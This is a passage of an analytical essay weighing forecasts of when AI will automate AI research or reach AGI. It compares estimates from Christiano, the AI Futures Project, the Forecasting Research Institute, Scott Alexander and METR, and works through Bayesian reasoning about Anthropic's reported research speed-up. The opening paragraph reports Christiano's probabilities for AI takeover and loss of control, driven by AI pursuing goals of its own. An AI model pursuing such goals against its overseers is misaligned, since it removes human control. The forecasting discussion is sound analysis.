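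His more alarming statements are about a different event, AI takeover. In the lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says the risk of takeover is high within three years and that there is some risk even within six to twelve months. According to Infobae, in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These estimates combine the speed of takeoff with the chance that AI pursues goals of its own, and Christiano says he has no quantitative model behind them. Someone could accept his view of the feedback loop and still give a much lower number because they expect safety methods to work.

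Christiano's evidence also raises the question of which tasks to count. He said that on a benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, the share AI completed acceptably rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year, and that AI made more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade. Mathematics is close to ideal as checkable work. The Redwood Research post estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on ordinary tasks inside AI companies. By these estimates, the same AI's time horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked software tasks than on the ordinary company tasks.

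Naam criticises the AI Futures Project's forecasts because he sees a much larger and growing shortfall on real work. However, he requires AI to succeed 80% of the time, while the Redwood Research estimate uses 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives by far the latest dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's survey from April and May 2026, in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, said 2047. The panel put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80%, so the chance by 2050 is about 40%.

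Definitions explain only part of the gap between 2050 and 2027. AGI in the survey has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a much higher bar than SAR, which only has to do AI research, but probably a lower one than TED-AI, which the AI Futures Project gives about even odds of arriving before 2028. The panel also answered six months before METR's report, and its members did not assume that development would go as fast as possible. Even so, most of the difference must come from expectations about the feedback loop and about how long some occupations will take to automate.

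Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives a wide range of dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He puts the chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest unknowns in his model, because nobody knows what happens when there is far more AI talent than compute. He adds a separate lag for adoption, with even odds that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years later.

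Recent track records are some evidence against the panel's forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd underestimated it too. This is a reason to expect faster progress than the panel does over the next year or two, but errors about benchmarks are much weaker evidence about whether the last few occupations will take three years or twenty to automate.

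### Whether one company's data was enough

A forecast of SAR is about the first company to reach it, so evidence from one leading company can be enough in principle. If Anthropic's research keeps accelerating, slower progress elsewhere would hardly delay the milestone. But it is hard to measure how much Anthropic's research is accelerating and how much of that acceleration comes from AI.

Suppose AI's true speed-up is either 1.7x or 1.2x, with prior chances of 4% and 96%, and that METR would report about 1.7x 60% of the time if that is the true figure and 10% of the time if it isn't. Such a report would then raise the chance of 1.7x to only 20%. If METR reported 1.7x wrongly only 1% of the time, the chance would rise to 71%. Someone who started at 15%, because they distrusted a model with a history of errors, would end up at 51% even with the 10% error rate. So whether the revision was reasonable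 depends on how much one trusted both the August model and METR.

METR's uncertainty is large on this scale. The bottom of its range implies an AI speed-up of about 1.2x, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues used for May and would justify little change to the August forecast. Most outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted the key evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much", while Cotra, who now works at METR, asks for much more and better concrete evidence.

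Several of the other methods in the November update also use Anthropic's figures, so together they provide less support than the same number of independent methods would. Staff reports, the share of work that AI leads and the company's index could all be misleading in the same direction if Anthropic had just caught up with a change in training methods that other companies made earlier. Data from OpenAI would be a better check, but on real work its agents have improved quickly by one standard of reliability and hardly at all by another.

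The evidence justifies earlier dates, and the record of forecasts that were too slow strengthens the case. But moving Lifland's median by about three years requires taking both METR's central estimate and its 80% guess nearly at face value. A forecast close to Zvi's, a little under even odds for SAR in 2027, fits the evidence better, with a long tail of later dates in case the speed-up proves smaller or temporary.

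The possibility of a deliberate slowdown lowers all of these odds further. If SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 at full speed, and there is a 30% chance that pauses or regulation delay it past the end of the year, the overall chance is 42%. The AI Futures Project has explicitly excluded such slowdowns only since August, so the dates it forecast before and after then are not perfectly comparable. Three weeks after the November update, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next pretraining run. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters who did well on AI capabilities have a much worse record on politics, which increasingly shapes what happens. The chance of such a delay is therefore at least as hard to estimate as anything in the models.
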